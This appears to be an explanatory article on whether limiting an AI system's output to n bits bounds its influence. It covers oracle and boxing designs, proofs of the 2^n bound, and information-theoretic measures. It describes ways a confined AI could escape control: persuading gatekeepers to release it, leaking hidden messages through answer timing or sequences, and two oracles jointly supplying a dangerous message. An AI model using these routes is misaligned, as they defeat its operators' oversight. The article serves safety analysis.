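# Does a short output limit an AI system's influence? The n-bit bound on optimization over outcomes

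## The claim that a short output limits what an AI can do

The n-bit bound is an argument in AI safety about systems that can affect the world only through a narrow channel. An AI system that can output only n bits can send at most 2^n different messages, however capable it is. According to the argument, it can therefore choose between at most 2^n ways for the world to go, which looks like very little power when n is small. Such a limit would interest researchers who doubt that anyone can reliably give a highly capable AI system the right goals, because it would hold even for a system with the wrong ones.

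Suppose a mining company seals an AI system in a room with no network connection and no machinery. Its only output is a row of three lamps on the outer wall, each on or off, which it sets once, at noon. The company wants to know which of eight sites to drill first, and a card next to the lamps matches each pattern to a site. Three lamps make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, including all three dark, so the system can choose among at most eight futures. There may be fewer, because two patterns can lead to the same future. If the company has just sold two of the sites and would ignore a recommendation to drill either one, the system has only seven futures to choose from.

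"Output" in this argument means everything about the system that the outside world can tell apart, including silence, and n is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For the lamps, n is 3. A "future" is a probability distribution over what happens after an output, because drilling and most of what follows from it involve luck. Each of the eight futures therefore allows a great many exact histories of the world.

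### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Each bit halves the list of candidates, so three bits are enough to pick one of eight, and twenty bits to pick one of 1,048,576.

Entropy measures the average uncertainty of a variable in bits, even when its possible values are not equally likely. It is H = Σ p·log2(1/p), where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. If all eight sites are equally likely to be the answer, the entropy is 3 bits. If the company's staff already expect site one with probability one half, and the other seven sites share the remaining half equally, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits, because half the time the answer is the one they expected. The entropy of eight possible answers can't exceed 3 bits, however the probability is spread, which is why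 the size of a channel caps the information that can pass through it.

Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable are removed, on average, by learning another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average entropy left once Y is known. If all eight answers are equally likely, and four of the sites lie north of a river and four south, a passer-by who learns only which bank the crew are drilling on removes 1 bit of the 3. If the crew instead follow the lamps half the time and otherwise roll an eight-sided die, someone who sees exactly where they drill learns only about 0.8 bits about what the lamps showed, even though the lamps still have eight patterns.

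### Optimization as hitting a small target

The argument uses a measure of power that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out in two blog posts. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost every way of arranging those atoms would produce something other than a car, so the car's designers hit a tiny target in an enormous space. To calculate how tiny a target is, Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by how much the optimizing process prefers them, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. This fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal gives the optimizer's power in bits. An optimizer that exerts 20 bits can hit a target that is about one in a million.

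The score is defined only relative to the optimizer's own ranking of outcomes. A safety limit based on this measure therefore needs to hold for every possible ranking, because the concern is a system whose preferences people have misjudged.

The follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), described the score as the improbability of the event "in the absence of optimization" and gave the smallest possible case. A single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set, so there is one bit of entropy. Someone who forces the switch into the right position removes that bit and exerts one bit of optimization. The score measures how small the target was, regardless of the stakes.

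How small a target looks depends on what it is compared with. A reader of the first post objected that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he could probably build a motor vehicle, while on a desert island he might manage a litter. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimization processes rather than optimizers: a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as the crew that builds it. This matters a good deal for a system with a short output. If a system controls one lamp, and a clerk orders a Corolla when it lights up, the system has exerted an astronomical number of bits relative to random arrangements of atoms. Relative to a coin toss that decides whether the lamp goes on, it has exerted only one bit, because that baseline already includes the engineers and factories that produce the car.

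The n-bit argument needs the coin toss. Its baseline is the set of probabilities that outcomes would have if the output were drawn at random, by default with all 2^n outputs equally likely, while the rest of the world, car factories and all, stays as it is. Bits of optimization are then the number of times the baseline probability of a target must double to reach the probability the system achieves:

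bits of optimization = log2(probability achieved ÷ baseline probability)

When the system is certain to hit the target, this gives the same result as Yudkowsky's method applied to that baseline. In the mining example, suppose only one of the eight sites holds ore. Three coin tosses in place of the system would pick that site with probability 1/8. A system that always names the right site raises this probability to 1, which is three doublings and so 3 bits. A system that is right half the time exerts 2 bits, and one that is right one time in eight exerts none.

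One could object that such a score ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later discussion of the subject, describes an attempt to include this by measuring what share of the expected value above the worst possible outcome comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But anyone can make the measured optimization as low as they like by adding a terrible outcome with probability zero to the list, without changing anything in the world. Adding such an outcome doesn't affect the probability of hitting a target, but a score based only on that probability counts a bit used to choose the office carpet the same as a bit used on the world-saving switch.

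### Where the argument comes from

The idea of controlling an AI system by limiting its output grew out of work on "oracles", superintelligent systems that only answer questions. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. The standard treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which Bostrom wrote with Armstrong and Sandberg, his colleagues at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They reviewed various methods of controlling oracles and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

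Stuart Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why removing a system's physical means of acting is not enough. A confined system that talks to people can try to persuade them to let it out. As evidence, the paper cites a game in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who stood to win $10 if they kept him in. Three of the five let him out. Five games between humans prove little about machines, but they do show that a conversation leaves a lot of room for influence.

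Armstrong therefore suggested narrowing the output channel. An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need considerably longer to manipulate anyone. He noted that this protection weakens with use, because each answer is another chance to pass on a hidden message. (Three possible answers carry about 1.6 bits, so a hundred such questions allow nearly 160.) Richer answers, such as the first three significant figures of a probability, also widen the channel, though they may save some follow-up questions. He also worried that the oracle could push human development in some direction through the plain content of its answers, without any hidden message, a risk that no amount of narrowing removes. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) later named this type of design the low-bandwidth oracle.

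Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on the online AI alignment reference site Arbital, takes the idea to its limit. Its later part is still in note form. Alice wants a safe question-answering AI, and Bob points out flaws in each of her designs. She puts the system in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio downlink for the answers. Bob replies that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the machine's transistors, which the machine may be able to affect. She wraps the system in three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but he says it can still manipulate the person who reads the answers. She cuts the answer to a few bits. He says the timing of the answer also carries information, so she fixes when it arrives.

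By now the output is tiny, and Bob asks what anyone could do with it. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob wouldn't trust the reply, because a system with the wrong goals might coordinate with AI systems built later, and any answer it gave could be steering the world towards a hostile one. Alice finally proposes that the AI only search for proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. A simple checking program reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob concedes that "this complete system might actually work", but says that it is now useless.

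Alice protests that the box could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, and could greatly advance mathematics. Bob, who speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that the hard part of their work is coming up with the right theorems, and that such a box would have put them ahead by a week or a month. When she proposes that it also suggest theorems, he objects that this would give it a rich output channel again. Arbital's *Boxed AI* treats the same difficulty as central to every scheme of this kind: the channel must be too limited for the AI to manipulate its operators, yet still deliver something that matters.

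In the dialogue, Alice's question about the two policies and her theorem checker each deliver a single bit, but Bob rejects the question and accepts the checker. The difference is that the checker constrains what the bit can mean. The AI cannot produce a 1 for a theorem that has no proof; it can only withhold a proof it has found. With the two policies, it can name whichever it likes. Bob's judgement therefore depends on more than the number of bits, and an argument based only on that number has to explain why the number is enough.

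### The four premises

Put together, these pieces give an argument with four numbered premises.

1. The outside world receives one of only 2^n outputs.
2. The system therefore chooses among at most 2^n futures.
3. A choice among at most 2^n futures is at most n bits of optimization.
4. Few bits of optimization mean limited influence.

The premises are different kinds of claims. Premise 1 is an engineering claim. It holds for the mining company only if the lamps cannot flicker, glow at half strength or light up early, and Alice's exchange with Bob over timing shows how easily a designer misses such things. Premise 2 is a causal claim that the output is the only way the system affects anything outside its room. Premise 3 is a mathematical claim, and it has a short proof given the baseline of random outputs.

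The other three premises are useful only if premise 4 holds, and premise 4 is the least precise. Yudkowsky stated something close to it in 2008, when he wrote that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future towards what it prefers could do humanity neither much harm nor much good. That fits Bob's view that the theorem checker is both harmless and useless. It fits less well with Yudkowsky's own example of a switch, where one bit decides whether the world survives. A defender of premise 4 can answer that the danger lies in the wiring rather than the bit, since somebody had to wire up the switch before one bit could matter so much. This leaves open whether people can tell in advance that they have connected a system to such a switch.

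An n-bit output lets a system exert at most n bits of optimization, and it may exert far fewer if it lacks foresight, meaning information about which output leads to which future. The mining company's system can exert 3 bits only if its data show where the ore is. Without those data, it does no better than the coins. It is hard for operators to know how far below n a system is. Armstrong thought that restricting what an oracle takes in would help less than restricting what it gives out, because a very capable system could deduce a great deal from the questions alone. *The Power of Intelligence*, however, questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, because the laws of physics would limit even a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability.

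The other challenge comes from chaos. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. A lit lamp warms the air slightly more than a dark one, and given enough time, that could make the difference between a storm and a calm day on another continent, and later between two quite different histories. Anyone who counts every altered storm as influence will reject premise 4, since a single bit would then be enough to change nearly everything. If only changes that a system could aim at count, the answer depends on how far ahead it could predict the weather that would follow from lighting the lamp or leaving it dark.

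## How to count the bits in an output

The mining company can count its system's possible outputs by multiplying 2 × 2 × 2. Outputs are harder to count for most systems, and premise 1, that the outside world receives one of only 2^n outputs, depends on getting the count right.

Besides silence, the count has to include the time of the answer, if the system controls it. Suppose a system has one hour to reply "yes" or "no", and the people outside can see in which minute the reply arrives. That gives 2 × 60 = 120 outputs, and silence makes 121, so n is about 6.9 bits rather than 1. If a relay holds the reply until the hour is up, the system can't use the minute to send information, and three outputs remain, or about 1.6 bits. If the relay also shows "no" whenever no reply has arrived, silence and "no" look the same from outside, and n is 1.

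The bits to count are those that remain after the last device that discards information. A system may write an eighty-page geological report, but if a simple program passes on only the number of the recommended site, the company receives one of eight numbers and n is 3. If an engineer reads the report before passing on the number, the count has to cover every report the system could have written, because the engineer is part of the outside world and may act on anything in the report.

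### Length and entropy are different things

The length of a text is a poor guide to n. If a company has already written two forty-page letters and the system only chooses which one to send, n is 1. If the system instead picks one symbol from a menu of 1,024, n is 10.

Entropy is not a safe substitute for n, although researchers can estimate it from samples. Suppose a system reports every morning whether a mine shaft is safe, and reports "safe" on 99 mornings out of 100. The entropy of its report is only about 0.08 bits because the report is so predictable, but n is still 1 because the system can report "unsafe" on any morning. Entropy describes how a system tends to behave under the conditions in which someone measured it. A system with the wrong goals might behave differently later, so a limit that has to hold for such a system can't depend on entropy.

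### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle is designed around this count. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a version of the paper that named the design, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward if it escapes, and at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle with unrestricted output would choose that one. The low-bandwidth oracle can't, because it can only choose from a list L of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect are safe. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with "yes" or "no". The number of entries in L, including a blank answer, determines n.

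Designers can read and think about every answer on a list of thirty. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message, K, and allowing everything shorter. If K is 20 bits, the permitted strings are 0 to 19 bits long. There are 2^20 − 1 of them, so n is just under 20. But K depends on what people are prepared to do when a message arrives. For someone sitting at Yudkowsky's world-saving switch, the shortest dangerous message is one bit long. Designers who are unsure of K have to choose a much smaller list than they would like.

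The list L and the reward together define the question. If L names the companies on a stock exchange, the designers can ask which share will do best next week by setting the reward to (|L| − r) ÷ (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen share's rank that week. The reward is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst. With 500 companies, n is about 9 bits. Harder questions need a comparison. To find out which of several research projects deserves money, the designers can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did, even if their judgement of "better" is entirely subjective.

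In both cases people act on the answer before they judge it, so a share's price may rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or leaves a blank. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. *Contest*, a later post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, accepted that a low-bandwidth oracle's answer is a self-confirming prediction. Its argument for safety was that the oracle has only a few answers to choose from.

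Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the system cares only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time and dangerous together. In an online discussion of *Oracle paper*, a reader asked whether the paper assumed an oracle incapable of long-term planning. The reply was that an oracle maximising an episodic reward has no interest in the long term, and the reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice". (They were discussing the paper's other design, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, but both designs need the assumption.) The objection is fair, because whether a trained system really cares about one answer at a time is a question about its goals, and the n-bit argument was attractive because it didn't depend on those. If the assumption fails,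 the remaining limit is the total number of bits over all the answers.

### Why bits add up over questions

An oracle that answers twice from the same list L gives the outside world one of |L| × |L| possible pairs of answers. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the bits add, and m answers carry up to m × log2|L| bits. Checking each answer on the list doesn't check the pairs, so a list of safe answers doesn't guarantee safe pairs.

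Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with designers who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Each oracle picks one of 32 messages, so together they pick one of 32 × 32 = 1,024. Checking the 32 short messages does not check any of the 1,024 combined ones.

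The arrangement is still safe if the designers can check the first half of the answer by itself. They run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. For example, they can check each half of the combination to a lock with two 32-position dials if each dial clicks when it is set correctly. If the dials don't click, nobody can judge the first half until the second arrives, and each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message in the hope of a larger reward for both. The total is 10 bits either way, but checking each half limits what those bits can mean, much as the theorem checker did in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the provability oracle.

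Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't raise the total number of bits. In Twenty Questions, the player does this, and the answers still form one of only 2^20 possible sequences.

How much a few bits help depends heavily on the questions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its attempt. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, Haiku solved between 23% and 72% after revision on the easier benchmarks and between 7% and 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from only twelve problems. In a control run, Haiku answered its own questions, so Opus contributed no bits. This did nearly as well on the easier benchmarks, because much of the gain came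 from Haiku rereading its own work.

Their results on AIME, a mathematics competition, are odder. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten yes/no replies, or 10 bits, are enough to identify it by halving the range each time. Opus had the correct answer when it replied, yet the ten replies rescued only about 7% of the problems, fewer than Haiku rescued alone. Haiku asked about the steps of its solution and never about the number, so the replies conveyed very little information about the answer.

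### How many bits a language model can put out

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 128,815 tokens for the model DeepSeek-V3. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives 129,280 rows for the table that turns that model's tokens into numbers. Both figures are just under 2^17 = 131,072, so one token carries at most 17 bits. Smaller vocabularies lower this limit only slightly. The Solar Open report lists 50,280 tokens for OLMo 3, which allows about 15.6 bits per token.

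An answer of up to 500 tokens can therefore carry at most 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits. This limit includes the choice of when to stop, because an answer that stops early can be treated as one that repeats an end marker up to the full length, as Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) do in *LLM Probability Concentration*. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), tokens average between 3.6 and 4.8 characters across nine collections of English text, so 500 tokens is roughly 1,800 to 2,400 characters, or most of a printed page. Singling out one living person takes 33 bits, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, so 8,500 bits is enough to single out 257 people in a row.

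Most strings of 500 tokens are gibberish that models don't write, so a typical output uses fewer bits than the ceiling. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, was about each next token in its own reasoning. The average was between 1.01 and 1.27 bits, depending on whether the token belonged to a stock phrase such as "let's check", or about 1.24 bits when weighted by how often each kind of token occurs. The entropy of a text is the sum of these uncertainties, so 500 tokens come to roughly 620 bits, about 7% of the ceiling.

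Other measurements give somewhat larger figures. When Zhao and colleagues ran another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same reasoning, its predictions of the next token were less certain. Rinberg and colleagues compressed logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, using a small model adapted to each topic. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.74 bits per character for long GPT-5 prose and 0.77 for human prose, using a method that strips the text to letters and spaces and needs no language model. At four characters per token, the GPT-5 figure is about 3 bits per token.

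| Measurement | Bits per token | Bits in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, with a vocabulary of about 130,000 | 17 | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B on its own reasoning (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.24 | 620 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B reading the same text (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.9 | 950 |
| Compressed chat logs (Rinberg and colleagues) | 1.4 | 700 |
| GPT-5 long prose (*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*) | about 3 | about 1,500 |

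Even 620 bits are enough to name eighteen people, so free text can carry a lot of information on any of these estimates. The lower estimates also vary with the text and its context. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the median uncertainty of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was about 0.03 bits per token on its own chat answers and about 2.5 bits on ordinary web text. Yang and colleagues found that uncertainty usually falls as a text goes on, and that unexpected material in the context raises it again. QwQ-32B's average comes from texts of more than 11,000 tokens, so its first 500 tokens probably carry more than 620 bits.

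Operators can enforce a 1,000-bit limit by compressing each answer before it leaves the machine, sending only codes of exactly 1,000 bits, padded where necessary, and rebuilding the text outside with a copy of the same compressor. The outside world then receives one of at most 2^1,000 codes, or nothing, whatever text the system tends to write. Most ordinary 500-token answers would fit, but very strange ones would not. The two copies have to agree exactly, though, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between machines can ruin the decoding.

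### Choosing among drafts

The count falls much further if the system selects a text that someone else has written. If a trusted source, such as a person or a weaker model, writes 16 drafts and the system picks one, n is log2 16 = 4 bits, however long the drafts are. Doubling the number of drafts adds one bit, so a choice among 1,024 drafts is 10 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues propose the same arrangement for passing on a strong model's knowledge in few bits. The small model would write N candidate answers and the large one would pick the best, which takes log2 N bits. When they tried this, the responses became longer and the gain in compression disappeared. That is a problem for compression but matters much less when the only aim is to keep n small. A larger drawback is that the result can never be better than the best draft, so a weak source of drafts greatly limits what the system can contribute.

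The count of 4 bits also assumes that the system only chooses among the 16 drafts and doesn't write or change them. If it may also edit the punctuation, and each draft has 30 optional commas, n rises to 34. If it may instead reject all 16 drafts, there are 17 possible outputs and n is about 4.1. If the system writes the drafts itself and people outside see all of them, n is the size in bits of everything it wrote.

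n is small when people or a simple program fix the options in advance and rarely consult the system, for example when it chooses which site to drill, which of five grades to give a medical scan, or whether a launch should go ahead. The upper limit on n is thousands of bits for a single answer from a chat assistant, and 17 million bits for an agent that writes a million tokens over a long task.

Bits are harder to count when a system gives tiny answers very often. A spam filter that judges a million messages a year outputs one bit per message and a million bits in all. If no result depends on more than a few verdicts, only those few bits count toward any given result, but operators would have to show that the verdicts can't combine to have a larger effect. Without such an argument, the safe figure is the total. If an editor lets a system choose among 16 drafts a thousand times a year, the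 choices carry 4 bits each and 4,000 bits in total, about half the maximum for a single page of free text.

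## What an n-bit output provably limits

Once operators have counted the outputs, they can check premises 2 and 3 by hand. By premise 2, the system can choose among at most 2^n futures, and by premise 3, this choice amounts to at most n bits of optimization. Both proofs are short, but each has a condition that is easy to miss.

### Counting futures

Each output a has exactly one future, P(· | a), which gives the probability of everything that might happen after a. So there can't be more futures than outputs. This proves premise 2, as long as the output is the system's only effect on the world.

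Each future is a probability distribution, so the mining company's system chooses one of eight distributions, and chance then determines which event occurs. Choosing at random doesn't help the system. If it tosses a coin between two patterns, the probability of any target is the average of its probabilities under the two, which can't exceed the higher one.

The count grows if the system can observe something before it chooses. Suppose it can tell whether it rained overnight. It can then follow a rule such as "site one after rain, site five after a dry night". There are 8 × 8 = 64 such rules, and each may lead to a different future as seen from the evening before. With k possible observations there are (2^n)^k rules. Premise 2 is therefore true only at the moment of choice, when the system has made its observation and 2^n futures remain.

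### The 2^n inequality

Let S be any target, meaning any set of outcomes that someone might want or fear. Its baseline probability B(S) is its average probability over all 2^n outputs:

B(S) = (1 ÷ 2^n) × Σ P(S | a), where the sum runs over every output a.

Let a* be the output that makes S most likely. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum:

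P(S | a*) ≤ Σ P(S | a) = 2^n × B(S)

Dividing by B(S) and taking logarithms gives log2(P(S | a*) ÷ B(S)) ≤ n. The left side is the number of bits of optimization, so this proves premise 3. The proof uses no facts about S, so the limit holds for every ranking of outcomes at once, which a safety limit requires.

Suppose drilling hits a gas pocket with probability 1% at seven of the sites and 9% at the eighth. The baseline is 2%, so the inequality allows at most 8 × 2% = 16%. The system can raise the probability only to 9%, by choosing the eighth site. It could reach 16% only if the other seven sites carried no risk.

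The limit also holds when the system sees an observation o before choosing its output a. For each o, the same step gives P(S | o, a) ≤ 2^n × B(S | o), whichever output the system chooses. Averaging both sides over the observations, weighted by how often each occurs, shows that the system's overall chance of S is at most 2^n × B(S).

For example, it rains on half of all nights. After rain, drilling at site one causes a cave-in 24% of the time, and after a dry night, drilling at site two causes one 8% of the time. No other choice is dangerous. Setting the lamps at random causes a cave-in 3% of the time after rain and 1% after a dry night, or 2% overall, so the limit is eight times that, 16%. A system optimizing for a cave-in that can't see the weather does best by always naming site one, which causes a cave-in 12% of the time. If it can see the weather, it can name the dangerous site and reach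 12% + 4% = 16%, the limit. Having 64 rules to choose from helps the system get closer to the limit but doesn't raise it.

The proof is slightly different for a system that answers many times and sees the results in between. The probability of a complete history, meaning every output and observation in order, is the product of the world's probabilities for each observation and the system's probabilities for each output. If random outputs replace the system's, the world's factors stay the same. The system's factors are at most 1 each, while those for the random outputs multiply to 1 ÷ 2^n, where n is the total number of bits in all the outputs. Every history is therefore at most 2^n times as likely with the system as with random outputs, and so is any target made up of such histories.

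The same limit applies to good outcomes. Suppose the ore lies under one of 64 plots, and the three lamps can only indicate a block of eight plots, from which the crew pick one at random. If the lamps are set at random, the crew find the ore 1 time in 64, and a system that knows the exact plot raises this only to 1 in 8. With n = 10, an outcome with a baseline probability of one in a million can't become more likely than about one in a thousand. The company can do better without adding lamps by improving the options. If a geologist first narrows the 64 plots to eight that contain the ore with probability 80%, the system can use the same three lamps to direct the crew to the ore 80% of the time.

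### Wentworth's theorem

The 2^n inequality says how likely a final outcome can become. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proved a related result about every stage between the output and the outcome. He measured optimization by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log2(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P is the distribution that actually holds, Q is a reference distribution, and the sum runs over the possible values x. For each x, the logarithm gives the number of doublings from its reference probability to its actual one, and the sum averages these numbers, weighted by P. In Wentworth's example, a marble could be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. Each of those is now four times as likely as before, so the divergence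 is 2 bits. Exchanging P and Q would make the divergence infinite, because twelve of the slots have probability zero under the new reference.

Wentworth's theorem says that the divergence never increases with distance from the optimizer. Here M0 is the output, M1 is the manager's decision, M2 is the place where the crew drill, and so on. The proof compares the case where the system produces M0 with the case where M0 comes from the reference distribution. The rest of the world works the same way in both, so the probabilities of M1 given M0 are identical.

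A divergence between joint distributions splits into parts, according to what mathematicians call the chain rule:

D(M0, M1) = D(M0) + D(M1 | M0)

The last term is the average divergence of M1 once M0 is known, and it is zero because the manager responds to the lamps in the same way whoever lit them. The same divergence can be split in the other order:

D(M0, M1) = D(M1) + D(M0 | M1)

Divergence is never negative, so D(M1) ≤ D(M0, M1) = D(M0). The same argument gives D(M2) ≤ D(M1), and so on along the chain. If the reference is a uniform draw, D(M0) is n minus the entropy of the output, so it is at most n.

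In the mining example, suppose the system always names site five. The divergence at the lamps is 3 bits. If the crew roll a die half the time, as in the first section, they drill at site five with probability 9/16 and at each other site with probability 1/16. The divergence at the drill is then about 0.8 bits, and no later event can increase it.

A reader pointed out that a standard information theory textbook already contained the result, as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. With a uniform reference, this means that the order an optimizer creates tends to disappear over time. The same reader questioned Wentworth's diagram, in which some later variables acted back on earlier ones. The proof requires each stage to carry everything that passes from the system to later stages.

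A system that can observe the world breaks this condition. Suppose it sees a coin toss and lights its single lamp for heads. The lamp is on half the time, just as with random outputs, so the divergence measured on the lamp alone is zero. But the lamp always matches the coin, which would happen only half the time with random outputs, so the divergence measured on whether they match is 1 bit. The theorem holds again if the first stage includes the observation as well as the output. The observation has the same distribution whether the outputs are the system's or random, so it adds nothing to the divergence. The output given the observation adds at most n bits.

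For a single target, the theorem is weaker than the 2^n inequality because the divergence is an average. Take a system with n = 20 and an event whose baseline probability is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. If the system made the event happen half the time, the divergence would be about 19 bits, which the theorem permits. The 2^n inequality rules this out because it caps the event's probability at 2^20 × 2^-40, or about one in a million. The theorem is more useful for tracking the loss of influence along a chain of noisy steps.

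One reader tested the result on an online game. The game accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, and the player has an hour to do something absurd, such as making everyone in the game die at once, so n is 36,000,000. Anything the player can make likely must already have had a probability of at least about 2^-36,000,000 under random play. The player watches the screen while playing, so this needs the version of the 2^n inequality for repeated outputs.

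That limit rules out almost no outcome anyone would think of. Suppose 5,000 people are playing and, with random inputs, each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a given second, independently of the others. The probability that all of them die in that second is then 10^-30,000, or about 2^-100,000. Ten seconds of input carry 100,000 bits, so the bound can't rule out that a player with an hour could cause this. That doesn't mean the game gives anyone a way to do it.

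### Steering capacity

Both results compare the system with a baseline. Wentworth has also described a measure, steering capacity, that doesn't need one. The system is given a random goal, observes the world and then acts. Its steering capacity is the most information about the goal, in bits, that someone who sees only the outcome could learn under any way of choosing outputs.

Let G be the goal, O the observation, A the output and Y the outcome. The goal is independent of the observation, the system chooses A from G and O, and Y depends on O, A and chance. Then

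I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;Y | O) ≤ I(G;A | O) ≤ n

The first step holds because also learning O can't reduce what an observer knows about the goal, so I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;Y,O). The right side equals I(G;O) + I(G;Y | O), and I(G;O) is zero because the goal is independent of the observation. The second step holds because, with O fixed, the goal can affect the outcome only through the output, so the outcome can't contain more information about the goal than the output does. The third step holds because a variable can't carry more information than its entropy, and an output with 2^n possible values has an entropy of at most n bits.

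A system whose only output is three on/off lamps can reveal at most 3 bits about its goal. If there are 1,024 equally likely goals, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, an observer who watches everything that happens afterwards is still left with at least 7 bits of uncertainty on average. Steering capacity describes all the outcomes that different goals would have led to, so nobody can observe it in a single run, which has only one outcome.

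The 2^n inequality again limits success more tightly than the information bound does. If no two of the 1,024 goals can both come true, their baseline probabilities add up to at most 1 and so average at most 1/1,024. A system with three lamps therefore achieves a randomly assigned goal at most 8 times in 1,024, or 0.8% of the time. The information bound alone would allow about 40%. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the formula behind that figure, which sets the least an outcome must reveal about a goal when people achieve their goals at a known rate.

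The paper is mainly about how much power people keep when a machine assists them, but its mathematics applies to any agent with a goal. It also shows that an outcome can reveal a goal without achieving it. In one example with two goals, a working interface lets its user succeed 90% of the time, and the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the user had. Swapping the two controls leaves the 0.9 bits unchanged, but the user now never succeeds. Steering capacity is therefore a reliable upper limit on influence but poor evidence that an agent gets what it wants.

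### Empowerment

Steering capacity is closely related to empowerment, a measure from research on artificial life and robotics. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in *Empowerment* (2005) as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensor readings some steps later. A channel's capacity is the greatest mutual information between its input and its output, over all ways of choosing the input. The three researchers wanted a general reason for an animal or robot to prefer one situation to another, and they compared empowerment with mobility in the board game Othello, where players with more available moves tend to do better.

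Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open their review, *Empowerment*, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them more options. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the two extremes are an agent whose actions change nothing, which has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states, which has log2 N bits.

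Klyubin and his co-authors counted only effects that the agent itself can perceive. Turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right only if the agent notices which hand moved. That rule suits an animal learning to use its body, but it is wrong for a safety limit. The mining company's system has no sensors outside its sealed room, so its empowerment in the original sense is zero, yet it can still decide where the company drills. Steering capacity counts every outcome that an observer could distinguish, whether or not the system detects it.

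The 2005 definition also assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. A player of the online game reacts to the screen, which makes the information harder to count. For example, someone who always copies the latest weather report into a diary fills it with information about the weather but has no effect on the weather. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which at each step counts only what the newest state reveals about the actions so far, given all the earlier states. They prove that the information a series of events reveals about the goal is at most the directed information from the actions. The directed information is at most the empowerment, which is at most T × log2(number of actions) over T steps. For the game, this limit is again 36,000,000 bits.

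They also give an example in which the upper limit means very little. A person has four possible goals and three moves. One machine lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, which gives 9 bits of empowerment but reveals nothing about the goal and never helps to achieve it. Another machine responds only to moves towards the goals, which gives 3.7 bits of empowerment, and the person always succeeds.

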